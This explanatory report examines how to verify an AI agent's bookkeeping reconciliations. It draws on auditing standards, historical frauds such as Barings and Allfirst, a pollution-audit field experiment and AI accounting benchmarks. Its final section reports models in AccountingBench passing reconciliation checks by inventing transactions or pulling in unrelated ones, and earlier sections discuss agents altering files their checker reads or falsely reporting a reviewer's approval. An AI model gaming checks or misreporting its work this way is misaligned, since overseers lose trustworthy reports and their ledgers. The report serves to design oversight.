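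A company can have a manager sign for the agent's work so that a person is again responsible for it. The PCAOB expects those who sign the management representation letter to know about the matters it covers, either directly or through others in the organisation. A finance chief traditionally relies on staff whom she can question and who are accountable for their own work. If she has only the agent's report, her signature identifies who is responsible but adds no information about the ledger.

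### Confirmation without a go-between

The PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), which covers external confirmations, has the strictest rules about who handles the evidence. It requires the auditor to choose the items, send the requests directly to the bank or customer, and receive the replies directly. If a bank replies to the company by mistake, the auditor must ask the bank to resend the reply directly to the auditor. For cash held by a third party, the auditor must either obtain a confirmation or look directly at the third party's records, for example by viewing the account on the bank's secure website. Several large frauds, described in the next section, succeeded because the audited company handled the evidence.

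For an agent, the equivalent is for the checking program to get the bank statement by a route the agent cannot alter. The program could download the statement through its own read-only connection, using credentials the agent doesn't have. If the agent instead downloads the statement and saves it to a shared folder for the checker, the evidence has passed through the agent being checked. The PCAOB forbids auditors to use an intermediary whose controls the company can override, and a folder where the agent can change files fails the same test.

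An auditor can confirm a bank balance with a form that states the balance and asks the bank to agree, or with a blank form on which the bank fills in the balance. According to the PCAOB's standard, blank forms may give more reliable evidence, though fewer recipients answer them because they take more effort. A company can apply the blank-form method to automated checks by giving a second agent the bank file and asking for the total, without telling it that the first agent got $1,250,000.

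A negative confirmation asks the recipient to reply only if they disagree with the stated balance. Silence may mean that the balance is right or that nobody opened the letter, so the PCAOB does not accept negative confirmations alone as sufficient evidence. Alerts that appear only when something goes wrong have the same flaw. A checking program should instead send a report after every run, with the number of rows it compared, so that a missing report is a warning.

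External confirmation covers only what the outside party knows. A bank can confirm that 10,000 payments left the account, but not that the company posted each one to the right supplier in its ledger.

### COSO's controls for reconciliation agents

The auditing standards give little guidance on how a company should set up an agent, but COSO divides the uses of generative AI into eight capability types and gives minimum controls for each. One type covers automated transaction processing and reconciliation. Another covers workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution, where agents carry out several steps with little human input. An agent that cleans the bank file also falls under a third type, data transformation.

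| Capability type | Main controls COSO recommends | Effect on the payments example |
|---|---|---|
| Data transformation | Written rules, automated tests, approval of changes, reconciliation of raw and transformed data | Would find rows dropped during cleaning |
| Transaction processing and reconciliation | Posting authority by role, validated thresholds for automatic posting, locked settings, an exception queue, periodic manual re-performance | Could stop the plug or find it later |
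| Workflow orchestration | A responsible process steward, tests of unusual cases, simulation and joint approval of routing changes, audits of routing outcomes | Would mainly show whether work went to the right reviewer |

A threshold for automatic posting could help stop plug entries. A plug has no matching bank payment, so software that blocks unmatched entries would send it to a person. This works only if the agent cannot bypass the software or supply its own confidence score. Manual re-performance is a second safeguard, but COSO does not specify how often to do it or how large a sample to use.

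COSO's list for orchestration does not include redoing the reconciliation, and its list for reconciliation does not include comparing the raw and cleaned data. A company that classified its agent under only one type could therefore comply with every item on that list and still miss an important check. An agent that does the whole job needs the controls from all three types.

COSO also defines when a company relies on AI for a financial reporting control. If the AI matches entries to documents and a manager approves the posting using only the AI's output, the company is relying on the AI. The company must then keep the prompt, configuration and model version, explain its sampling, and retain enough evidence to show that the control worked. If the AI only suggests matches and the responsible employee redoes all or a sample of them, COSO does not count this as reliance, and the company may need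 less evidence about the AI.

A manager who reads only the AI's output has no independent evidence that it is correct. A record of the prompt and model version shows how the company produced a result, but the result may still be wrong.

Some of COSO's options are also too weak to catch false passes. The human review it describes ranges from complete re-performance to sampling the exceptions, and a reviewer who looks only at exceptions never examines the jobs the agent passed. COSO suggests tracking how often staff reverse automatic postings, but that rate can mislead because staff won't reverse a plug they haven't found.

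### May one agent check another?

COSO, KPMG and the FRC all warn that errors can spread through automated steps, and all want people to review or approve work at defined points. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) adds that an agentic workflow can combine traditionally separate roles in one process. It recommends giving agents only the access they need, keeping their actions traceable, and assigning people responsibility for critical judgements.

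COSO is the most encouraging about using agents to check other agents. It suggests comparing the outputs of independent AI models, or comparing an AI's output with that of a fixed algorithm, but it doesn't define how different two models must be to count as independent. KPMG is more cautious. It warns that a single flaw in a shared model can affect every agent that uses it, and that an agent may rationalise another's mistake or build on it because checking was not part of its task. KPMG tells companies to ask whether their agents share a model, but doesn't prohibit it.

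The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) is for audit firms that use AI in their own work, but the technical problem is similar to that of an agent checking its own data work. The guidance describes a "critic" role, in which a language model reviews an output that may come from another model. One model often fills several roles in a system, so the same model, with different prompts, may both produce the output and review it. The guidance also notes that a component meant to catch errors may itself perform poorly.

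The FRC also warns that the model coordinating a system may invent a conclusion and attribute it to another component. A coordinating agent could write that the reviewing agent approved the reconciliation when the reviewing agent had rejected it or never run. The confirmation rules suggest a remedy, which is to send the checker's verdict directly to the person who relies on it.

The closest PCAOB rule to this situation concerns people whose work an auditor wants to use. The auditor must assess their competence and objectivity, and must not use the work of someone with low objectivity, however competent they are. By that standard, an agent's high score on accounting tests would not be enough for an auditor to rely on its checks of its own postings. A separate agent might come closer to meeting the standard, but the PCAOB's criteria are qualifications, impartiality and intellectual honesty,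 and it is unclear how to assess the last two in a model. It makes more sense to measure how many planted errors the second agent finds after the first has missed them. None of these texts includes such a measurement.

How much checking is enough also remains open. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* (2026) lists system design, certification, staff education and human review as ways to gain confidence in an AI tool, and leaves the extent of each to professional judgement.

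### Organisations too small to divide duties

Like GAO, the PCAOB accepts compensating controls when a small company cannot separate duties. The auditor has to judge whether these controls work, and can count one only if it is precise enough to prevent or detect a misstatement that could be material.

Comparing the bank's total with the ledger's total each month would not meet this test if the owner's agent can post plugs. Reviewing every payment above $5,000 would be better, and might satisfy an auditor if only errors above, say, $50,000 are material and large payments account for most of the money. But it would miss the twelve payments, which average about $360, and the company could still pay those suppliers twice. Owners may therefore want a more precise control than their auditors require.

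COSO's non-reliance option is realistic for a small firm, because one person can redo a sample of the matches. That person should draw the sample from the bank's records and include items the agent reported as matched.

Small firms are also more likely to use an agent built into purchased accounting software, which makes its inner workings hard to examine. The vendor may offer a SOC 1 report, in which an independent auditor assesses the vendor's controls relevant to its customers' accounts. KPMG warns that a standard SOC 1 report may not cover the risks of agents, and that AI certifications generally don't address the risks in a particular accounting process. The customer may still have to do some of the checking.

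A fixed matching program can do much of that work without a second bookkeeper. It needs read-only access to the bank's data and the ledger, and the owner has to keep the agent from changing the program's code, input or results.

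## Financial frauds in which the person being checked supplied the evidence

A sound matching program can still give a false pass if the agent is able to change the file the program reads. Human checkers had the same problem at Barings, Allfirst, PFGBest and the city of Dixon, Illinois, where auditors or colleagues relied for years on evidence that came from the person they were checking.

Official inquiries and court records trace that evidence in detail, but they can't show how often such controls fail, because governments investigate disasters. A forged bank statement that an examiner spots in the first month seldom leads to an inquiry. In *Testimony of Daniel J. Roth*, Roth (2012), president of the National Futures Association (NFA), which polices futures brokers, told the US Senate that NFA staff had identified forged bank documents in several other, less famous cases. He said they had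 closed most fraudulent firms before the losses grew too large.

The four people in these cases also meant to deceive, and they looked for gaps in the controls. An agent that misreads a log isn't looking for gaps, so even a weak control will catch some of its mistakes. But the cases also involve honest colleagues who worked from a wrong record and reported a pass, as they would have if the record had been wrong by accident.

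### A zero balance at Barings

Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, collapsed in February 1995. The official inquiry's findings are in the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), and the Chancellor of the Exchequer summarised them to Parliament (Hansard, 1995).

In 1992, Nick Leeson became general manager and head trader of Barings Bank's futures subsidiary in Singapore. He was authorised to make low-risk trades on price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges. Almost from the start, he also bet on market movements without permission and hid the losses in an account numbered 88888.

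Leeson also ran the back office, which processes and settles trades, so he controlled both the trading and its records. In 1994 the bank's internal auditors recommended taking the back office away from him, but Barings failed to do so. The remaining checks were the annual audit by an outside firm and the London office's power to question his requests for money.

The auditors examined balances on the reporting date, so Leeson made sure account 88888 stood at zero that day. Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)*, a summary of a later court judgment, explains how. In most months from February 1993, he had false entries made at month-end to cancel the balance, and they were gone the next day. In 1992 his method was cruder. The group's securities company, which indirectly owned the Singapore subsidiary, sent money that reached the bank on 1 October, and Leeson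 recorded it as received on 30 September.

The month-end entries were plugs that hid unauthorised trading by forcing the account balance to zero for one night. The court held that the auditors, Deloitte & Touche, could reasonably assume that an account with a zero balance had no open trades. Their procedures would have caught any unauthorised trading that was not hidden this way.

The auditors had two clues that Leeson had failed to remove. One was the true date of the October payment, and the other was the margin, the deposit that backs a futures trade. The exchange required the Singapore subsidiary to collect more margin from its customers than it had to pass on to the exchange. The 1993 balance sheet instead showed more money at the exchange than the customers had supplied, because some of it was backing Leeson's own trades. The court found Deloitte negligent for failing to pursue either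 clue.

An account balance is weak evidence about someone who can post entries to the account, even when the auditor reads the balance correctly. At Barings, auditors needed to compare the books with what the bank had received and what the exchange held.

The London office made no such comparison. It sent Singapore most of the money that funded the losses, without independently checking the requests or trying to reconcile them with known trades. Managers generally believed they were lending to clients, and did not ask why clients with about £31 million of collateral were borrowing more than £300 million. The Independent reported that when Barings decided it needed to reconcile the client loans, it gave the job to its regional operations director and Leeson.

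The unauthorised trading at Barings lasted about two and a half years, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). Hidden losses passed £200 million at the end of 1994 and reached £827 million two months later, more than twice the group's recorded capital. Closing the remaining positions brought the total to £927 million. Neither the auditors nor the regulators discovered the true position before the bank collapsed.

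The Board of Banking Supervision called clear segregation of duties fundamental. The court noted that small brokers in Singapore usually put one person in charge of both the front and back offices, and thought this raised the risk only minimally. But the court was deciding what the auditors should have suspected at the time. The Board has the better argument on whether a second person in the back office would have stopped Leeson.

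### The trader's spreadsheet at Allfirst

At Allfirst, a Baltimore bank owned by Allied Irish Banks (AIB), traders worked in the front office, a separate middle office measured their risk, and a separate back office confirmed and recorded the trades. Bank policy also required staff to value trading positions each month using prices from a source independent of the traders.

John Rusnak, a currency trader, hid losses from about 1997 until February 2002. Promontory Financial Group and Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz explained the fraud to the banks' boards a month later in *Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks, p.l.c., Allfirst Financial Inc* (2002). The investigators called their findings preliminary because they had only 30 days and Rusnak refused to speak to them.

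In 1998, internal auditors found that the monthly rates were not independent. Management replied that the rates now came from an independent source, and an audit two years later confirmed this for the monthly rates. The daily rates were collected separately. Staff had once printed them from Reuters, a market data service, and checked them by hand. In 2000, a risk analyst began automating this work. Rusnak insisted that he needed access to the rates to monitor his own risk limit, and suggested a feed from one of his files. The analyst's new system therefore downloaded the rates from Rusnak's Reuters terminal to his hard disk, and then to a shared database available to all three offices.

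In July 2000, a colleague in risk assessment wrote in her notes, "This is a failed procedure." She asked why the back office could not get its own rates, and the analyst replied that Allfirst would not pay $10,000 for another data feed. The following spring, she and her successor asked Rusnak to email them the spreadsheet. The cells for the yen and the euro, the currencies he traded most, had links to his computer that bypassed Reuters.

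Allfirst did not start using a replacement until October 2001, and even then the download took place at Rusnak's terminal, onto a disk that only the back office could open. Nobody went back to check the old rates. Rusnak's prices matched an independent source when the bank fixed the control, which reassured the internal auditors. AIB's trading experts later established that he had manipulated the prices, apparently stopping in April 2001, around the time risk assessment staff obtained the spreadsheet.

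The bank's main risk measure, value at risk, had the same flaw. It estimates how much a set of positions could lose under all but the most extreme conditions. The employee responsible for checking it independently used a spreadsheet that took information from Rusnak's computer, including late-day trades that Rusnak had invented to make his position look smaller. AIB's staff found such trades on 52 of the 58 days they sampled. A check of the next day's records would have shown that the trades were missing.

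Rusnak's largest deception involved fictitious options, contracts that give the holder a right to buy or sell currency at a fixed price. He typically entered them in pairs, one sold and one bought for the same amount, so no cash changed hands. The sold option expired the same day and disappeared from the books, while the bought one stayed there as a valuable asset that the bank had never paid for.

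Allfirst's policy was to confirm every trade with the other party. Confirming these options meant telephoning Tokyo or Singapore in the middle of the night, and Rusnak apparently persuaded the employee responsible that offsetting pairs did not need to be confirmed.

An audit in August 2000 came close to finding the fraud. The auditors sampled 25 transactions to see whether staff had confirmed them, but only one was a currency option, and it was genuine. About half of the 63 currency options on the books were fake, so the auditors had roughly an even chance of finding a fake. Sampling five options would have raised the chance above 95%. A manager who redoes a random sample of an agent's jobs faces the same problem if the errors are concentrated in an unusual type of job.

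Telephone calls finally exposed Rusnak. In December 2001 a back-office supervisor noticed two trade tickets without confirmations and told an employee to obtain them. At the end of January he found two more and had the employee call the Asian banks that night. The banks either had no record of the options or did not trade such options. Rusnak then produced twelve written confirmations with counterfeit logos, which he had made on his computer and kept in a file labelled "fake docs". The total loss was $691.2 million, more than half of it from 2001.

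The people who valued Rusnak's positions did not work for him, and the investigators found no sign that anyone outside the treasury group knew of the fraud. An organisation chart would have made the valuation look independent. Somebody had to trace the exchange rate back to the computer that supplied it to discover that the valuation was not independent. The equivalent check for an agent is to find out which program last wrote the file that the checker opens.

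### A post office box in Iowa

Peregrine Financial Group, a futures broker that did business as PFGBest, kept customers' money in an account at U.S. Bank in Cedar Falls, Iowa. Its owner, Russell Wasendorf, controlled the account. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Default Judgment Order of Permanent Injunction and Other Ancillary Relief* (2013) gives the balances:

| Date | Balance in the firm's records | Actual balance |
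|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2010 | About $207 million | Less than $10 million |
| 30 March 2011 | About $218 million | Less than $10 million |
| 9 July 2012 | About $225 million | About $5 million |

The main control was confirmation by the bank, which both the outside auditor and the NFA used. The US futures regulator, the CFTC (2013), found that Peregrine's accounting staff had prepared the auditor's request and the envelope. The auditor posted the request herself, which appeared to meet the requirement in auditing standards for direct contact with the bank, but the letter went to a post office box that Wasendorf secretly controlled. He forged a bank employee's signature on the form and confirmed the false balance.

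The NFA's examiners also wrote to a post office box whose address they had taken from a letter purportedly from the bank. According to Roth, banks often use such boxes to handle the volume of confirmation requests, so the address did not look odd.

Wasendorf also received the bank statements himself. According to farmdoc daily, a University of Illinois publication, he altered the figures with a scanner and Photoshop and replaced the bank's return address with his post office box. The firm's accounting staff worked from the forgeries. Roth told the Senate that this made Peregrine's daily and month-end reconciliations false too. The accountants could have matched every line correctly and still had a balance that was wrong by more than $200 million.

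Wasendorf admitted in his plea agreement to embezzlement and forgery from the early 1990s until July 2012, though farmdoc daily dates the systematic forgery of the firm's financial statements to 2006. He defrauded more than 24,000 clients and misappropriated over $215 million, according to the CFTC (2015).

In June 2012 the NFA began another examination and told Peregrine it was switching to web-based bank confirmations. The firm had to authorise its participation, and Wasendorf did so on Sunday 8 July, a week after receiving the form. The next day he attempted suicide and left a note admitting the fraud. The NFA then directed Peregrine's staff to go to the bank and get the manager on a conference call. The manager said the account held about $5 million and that the balances on the 2010 and 2011 confirmations had also been inflated.

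The true balance therefore came by telephone, and the prospect of the electronic check seems to have exposed the fraud before the system returned an answer. This effect depends on the person under review having something to hide. An AI agent that had saved the wrong bank file would not react to news of a better check, so someone would still have to run the check to find the error.

Mailing a letter directly to the bank is no protection if the firm under review supplies the address. A checking program that connects to the bank itself has the same weakness if the agent supplies the account number or web address. As a remedy, the NFA proposed requiring brokers to give regulators view-only online access to the bank balances of customer accounts. A program would compare those balances with the brokers' daily reports and raise an alert for any material difference.

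### The account missing from Dixon's list

Rita Crundwell had handled all the finances of Dixon, Illinois, a city of about 16,000 people, since 1983. The city's auditors examined documents supporting its payments, and a clerk requested its bank statements. But Crundwell produced the documents and usually told the clerk which accounts to ask for.

In December 1990 Rita Crundwell, the comptroller of Dixon, Illinois, opened another bank account in the city's name, which she alone controlled. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Pleads Guilty to Federal Fraud Charge* (2012) describes how she used it on 8 September 2009. She moved $350,000 from two city accounts into a third, the Capital Development Fund, then wrote a cheque for the same amount to "Treasurer" and paid it into the secret account. To explain the payment to the auditors, she used a fictitious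 invoice purporting to be from the State of Illinois for a sewer project. Later that day she transferred $225,000 to her horse business to cover the purchase of a quarter horse.

An auditor who matched that $350,000 cheque to the city's bank statement and then to the invoice would have found that all three agreed. The bank statement was real, but only the invoice showed where the money had supposedly gone, and Crundwell had written it. When the city ran short of money, she told officials that the state was late with its tax payments.

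Crundwell also picked up the city's mail so that nobody else would see statements for the secret account. Holidays are normally a risk for a fraudster, because a stand-in may see what they have been hiding. Promontory Financial Group and Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz listed Rusnak's permission to trade on vacation among the reasons his fraud lasted. Crundwell, however, kept control of the evidence while she was away by having a relative or other city employees collect the mail and set hers aside.

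In 2011 Crundwell took twelve weeks of unpaid leave on top of her four weeks of paid vacation. The clerk filling in for her, Kathe Swanson, was in a hurry, according to the University of New Mexico's *Dixon Fraud*, and asked the bank for every account in the city's name rather than particular ones. One account, which Swanson had never heard of, showed spending on horses and jewellery. She told the mayor, who reported it to law enforcement that autumn. By the time Crundwell was arrested in April 2012, she had stolen more than $53 million, or about $3,400 for each resident.

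The secret account had existed for almost 21 years when Swanson found it. Finding it took no special audit technique, because this time the bank supplied the list of accounts. An agent that reports "all four files reconciled" has chosen which files to count, so checking whether the bank sent a fifth requires asking the bank.

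## Field experiments and statistics on who reports the check

Unlike famous frauds, field experiments can show how often reports are false in ordinary business and how much a better arrangement would improve them. Researchers have to measure the same thing twice, once through the usual reporter and once independently, then change the arrangement for some organisations and leave the rest alone. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment of this kind with factories in Gujarat, a state in western India.

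### Auditors whom the factories paid

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to commission an environmental audit every year. An audit firm visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the firm.

Under the rules, an auditor who files inaccurate reports can lose its certification, and no firm may audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But the regulator gave the reports little more than a formal review because it considered them unreliable. Factories paid about $480 on average for an audit, while an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly $800. This gap suggests that some auditors were not taking all the measurements they reported.

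The researchers worked with the regulator and studied all 473 factories in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that needed a private auditor under the rules. Within each region, they assigned about half at random to a new system, which changed four things:

- The researchers picked each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
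- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning, at the same chimney or waste pipe. The median repeat visit came ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges repeated readings at some of these factories too, so that the researchers could compare honesty under the two systems. The auditors there did not know their readings might be repeated.

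### False reports fell by about 80%

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges' repeat readings showed that 59% exceeded it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' figures fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the repeat readings. An auditor who invents a figure just under the limit saves the cost of measuring and attracts little attention.

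The pattern held across all the pollutants:

| Share of readings within the limit | Factory hires the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| According to the repeat measurement | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

These figures give a real-world estimate of *u*, the share of failures that the reporter reports as passes. Assuming auditors never reported a clean reading as a dirty one, *u* was about 65% under the old system and 14% under the new one. A report of compliance therefore multiplied the odds that a reading was within the limit by about 1.5 under the old system and 7 under the new one.

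Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system, so better auditors do not explain the change. Some false reporting continued under the new system. For airborne particles, 39% of its audit readings still fell in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

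Factories in the new system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at factories in the old system. Most of the improvement was in waste water. A few very dirty factories under the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11.

The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. The regulator seldom issued a closure warning or cut off the power when a factory was slightly over the limit. When a factory was over ten times the limit and the regulator acted, it took one of those two steps in more than 70% of cases. Accurate reports reduced pollution where somebody was likely to act on them. Similarly, an agent's honest list of twelve unposted payments improves the ledger only if somebody is likely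 to act on it.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the new system at $1,300 per factory and its benefits at $7,300, though the benefits figure depends on uncertain estimates of the harm from pollution.

### Why no single change gets the credit

Every factory in the new system got all the changes together, because the researchers had too few factories to test each change separately and doubted that some would work alone. If factories still chose their auditors, those with a reputation for leniency would win business even if some of their visits were repeated. If auditors were paid more but no visits were repeated, they could keep the money and go on inventing figures. If they were appointed at random but paid the old fee, they couldn't afford to take the measurements.

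Reported pollution in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, and the old system showed no such jump. This is limited evidence that the pay had an effect, because every auditor in the new system started on the bonus scheme at the same time, and something else that happened then could have caused the jump. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors reported more accurately at old-system factories after a recent repeat visit to one of their clients.

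A company that copies only the repeat measurements therefore can't assume that false reports will fall by 80%. The trial also lasted only two years, and the paper points out that the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

### US companies that assess their own controls

No comparable experiment exists for US company accounts, but the law has created a rough substitute. Under section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, managers of listed companies assess their own controls over financial reporting. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to give an opinion on those controls as well, but smaller companies are exempt.

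Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures* reports that 23.7% of the reports by management alone disclosed ineffective controls for fiscal 2021, while auditors found controls ineffective in 5.8% of their assessments. Jenkins (2018) notes that at least a third of the smaller, exempt companies disclosed ineffective controls every year, with a peak of almost 41% in 2014. These companies have fewer staff among whom to divide duties, so they probably have more weaknesses to disclose, and their higher rates do not necessarily mean that they are more honest.

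The useful comparison is between what exempt companies disclosed and what they would have disclosed if an auditor had looked. Filings don't list undisclosed weaknesses, so these can only be estimated from other signs, such as how closely a company that reports effective controls resembles companies with known weaknesses. The estimate can be wrong if exempt companies differ in ways that the accounts don't show.

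Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) estimate in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. According to freewritings.law (2018), they compared the growth in fees at exempt and non-exempt companies. They weigh the saving against $719 million in lower operating performance at companies that failed to fix their control weaknesses, and against $935 million in market value declines that were delayed because investors did not know about the weaknesses.

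The $719 million alone exceeds the fees saved. The $935 million is harder to count as a loss to society, because an investor who sold before the bad news gained at the expense of whoever bought the shares. Both cost figures depend on the estimate of undisclosed weaknesses, while the fees appear in company filings.

The results were different when a later rule change exempted some low-revenue companies from the internal control audit in 2020. *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit*, by McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, compared these companies with others just above the revenue threshold and found no evidence that the exempt companies' controls or accounts got worse. The newly exempt companies also rarely paid for an auditor's opinion voluntarily, which suggests that managers did not think it was worth the fee.

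That comparison is cleaner because companies on either side of a threshold are much alike. But two of its measures, reported weaknesses and misstatements, count only problems that somebody has found, so some problems may never enter the data if auditors stop looking. The third measure, unusual accruals (accounting adjustments not explained by the business's activity), avoids this difficulty but is an indirect sign of bad accounts.

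Outside auditors' opinions seem to contain some information about later fraud. The American Accounting Association's *Much criticized though it has been, this financial rule provides early warning* (2017) describes Donelson, Ege and McInnis's study of some 14,000 auditor opinions. Of 127 frauds that later came to light, 36 followed an auditor's report of a material weakness within the previous three years. The other 91 had no such warning, and most of the reported weaknesses involved errors and did not precede a known fraud.

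The US evidence tends to favor outside checking, but it is much weaker than the evidence from Gujarat because the exemption was not assigned at random and nobody measured the controls a second time.

### Who is exempt in late 2026

A 2010 law, which GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013) examines, grants the exemption to companies with a public float (the value of shares held by outsiders) below $75 million. In 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) extended it to companies with annual revenue below $100 million and a float below $700 million. Recently listed companies that qualify as "emerging growth companies" are also exempt for up to five years. Under SEC rules, managers at all these companies must still assess their own controls.

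In May 2026 the SEC proposed to go much further. Only companies with a float of at least $2 billion for two consecutive years would need an auditor's opinion on their controls (Goodwin, *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies*, 2026). Georgiev (2026), a law professor who opposes the current version, calculates that about 1,600 companies would lose the requirement, 58% of those now subject to it. Some would be large, such as GE Vernova, which has a float of $144 billion but would be exempt at first because it has not yet filed reports for 60 months. The plan was still a proposal at the end of October.

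The main argument for exemptions is cost. GAO reported in 2025 that Sarbanes-Oxley compliance is proportionally more burdensome for smaller companies, although companies rarely record the cost of complying with section 404(b) separately.

The exemption matters more when an agent does the reconciliations. If managers at an exempt company base their assessment of the controls on the agent's reports of its own work, all their evidence may come from the agent. The outside auditor still examines the annual accounts but does not have to give an opinion on the controls.

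### What a survey of detected frauds can show

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) collects fraud cases from its members every two years. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases, which had a median loss of $104,000 and typically lasted 12 months before detection. More than half occurred because controls were missing or somebody overrode them. PBMares, an accounting firm, attributes 33% to a lack of controls, 19% to override and another 18% to a lack of management review.

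These percentages describe only victims of fraud. If a third of all organisations lacked controls, finding the same share among victims would not suggest that lacking controls made fraud more likely. Calculating the risk requires data on organisations that had no fraud, which the survey does not collect.

ACFE also compares losses at fraud victims with and without particular controls. Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends* puts management review first, with a "55% reduction" in the median loss, followed by data monitoring at 53%. ACFE is more careful, writing that controls are "associated with" lower losses and quicker detection.

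The difference in wording matters because a control can lower the median loss without preventing any losses. Suppose two companies each suffer frauds of $20,000, $100,000 and $500,000. The company without data monitoring never discovers the smallest one, so the survey includes only its other two cases, with a median of $300,000. The other company's monitoring detects all three, so its median is $100,000. That is 67% lower, though both companies lost the same amount.

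Catching the small fraud is still worthwhile, but the percentage seems to measure a different benefit. Companies that pay for monitoring may also hire more carefully or have more honest managers, and the survey cannot separate those effects from the effect of monitoring.

ACFE's figures reflect reasonably well what investigators find, but they are a poor guide to how many false passes a control on an agent would catch, especially because ACFE counts only deliberate misconduct for personal gain. That excludes errors such as an agent misreading a loading log.

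### What carries over to agents

Repeat measurement can be applied directly to an AI agent's reports, because it can reveal a wrong report whatever the cause. The equivalent of the colleges' visits is to redo a random sample of the checks the agent reported as passed, using the source records and without telling the agent in advance which checks will be redone.

Repeat checks are easier to interpret in data work than in pollution measurement. A factory's emissions can change in the ten days between two visits, so the two readings can differ even if both are accurate. A saved bank file doesn't change, so if the company also keeps a copy of the ledger as it stood when the agent reported, a repeat check should match the agent's result to the cent.

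The deterrent effect is less likely to carry over to an agent, because it has no certificate or future fees to protect. The agent may make the same false report next month unless somebody uses the results to change it. A company should expect repeat measurement to find false passes, and should verify any drop in their number.

For an AI agent, pay has a counterpart only in training, where scoring reports against independently known answers corresponds to the second-year bonus. The training score should compare items one by one rather than copy the bonus formula exactly. That formula averaged the differences across nine pollutants, so an overstated reading for one could offset an understated reading for another, much as two swapped supplier payments cancel out in a total.

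Most companies buy their agents and have no say in their training, but they decide who appoints the checker. Just as a factory under the old system could shop around for a lenient auditor, a finance manager with a deadline can rerun a checking agent, reword its instructions or switch models until it reports a pass.

If the checker misses 10% of bad jobs, and its misses are independent between runs, a bad job has a 41% chance of passing at least once in up to five attempts. To prevent this, the company can have someone outside the finance team choose the checker and its instructions, and record every run in a log that the finance team cannot edit.

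## Tests of AI agents on bookkeeping and reconciliation

Researchers who test AI agents on invented company accounts already know the correct ledger and which errors they planted. They can therefore count how often an agent gets the books right and, in some tests, compare its summary with the work behind it. This is easier than checking auditors' readings in Gujarat, where engineers had to go back to the same chimney to learn whether a reading was right.

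### Passing the check with invented transactions

In July 2025 Penrose, a research team in New York, published AccountingBench, an early test in which models used real accounts to try to close a software company's books month by month. The test covered one year of the company's finances, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*, and Penrose compared the models' results with a certified accountant's.

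The models had to pass reconciliation checks along the way, and they consistently did, even when they had become badly confused about the accounts. Penrose explained that models could pass by "inventing false transactions or pulling in unrelated ones", according to readers who quoted the explanation in a discussion on frontpage, a site that republishes threads from the programmers' forum Hacker News. Penrose had explicitly told the models not to do this.

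An invented transaction is a plug entry. An unrelated transaction may be harder to find because it records a real payment that belongs somewhere else.

One reader noticed that a few models gave up instead, and said those were the ones to use. Another said Penrose's chart started close to an accountant's standard and got worse over the year. This decline would be expected if each month starts with the previous month's mistakes. The quotations show that models forced balances to agree despite instructions not to, but not how often.

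### What newer models do

Newer models can do a good deal of an accountant's work but seldom finish a hard task without a mistake. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 tasks at ten simulated companies. Mercor, which builds tests for AI models, ran the project with Ramp, a finance software company, and published it in July. Accountants and bookkeepers wrote the tasks, 61 of which are reconciliations. An agent must find and read about seven files per task, and a separate model grades its final answer against about 14 yes-or-no criteria.

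| Model | Criteria met, all tasks | Criteria met, reconciliations | Tasks fully correct, one attempt | Tasks fully correct, all eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.4% | 59.4% | 9.5% | 1.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 52.6% | 52.8% | 7.7% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.5% | 55.3% | 8.4% | 2.6% |
| Grok 4.5 | 40.8% | 47.4% | 4.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 24.4% | 28.5% | 0.2% | 0% |

On 93 of the 160 tasks, no model produced a fully correct solution in any attempt. Muse Spark 1.1 had the highest share of tasks solved fully at least once in eight tries, at 21.5%, but someone would have to know the answer already to pick out the correct try.

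These scores understate how well agents would do on ordinary bookkeeping. Benchek and colleagues started with 599 candidate tasks, found that leading models scored consistently high on them, and kept the companies on which three earlier models did worst.

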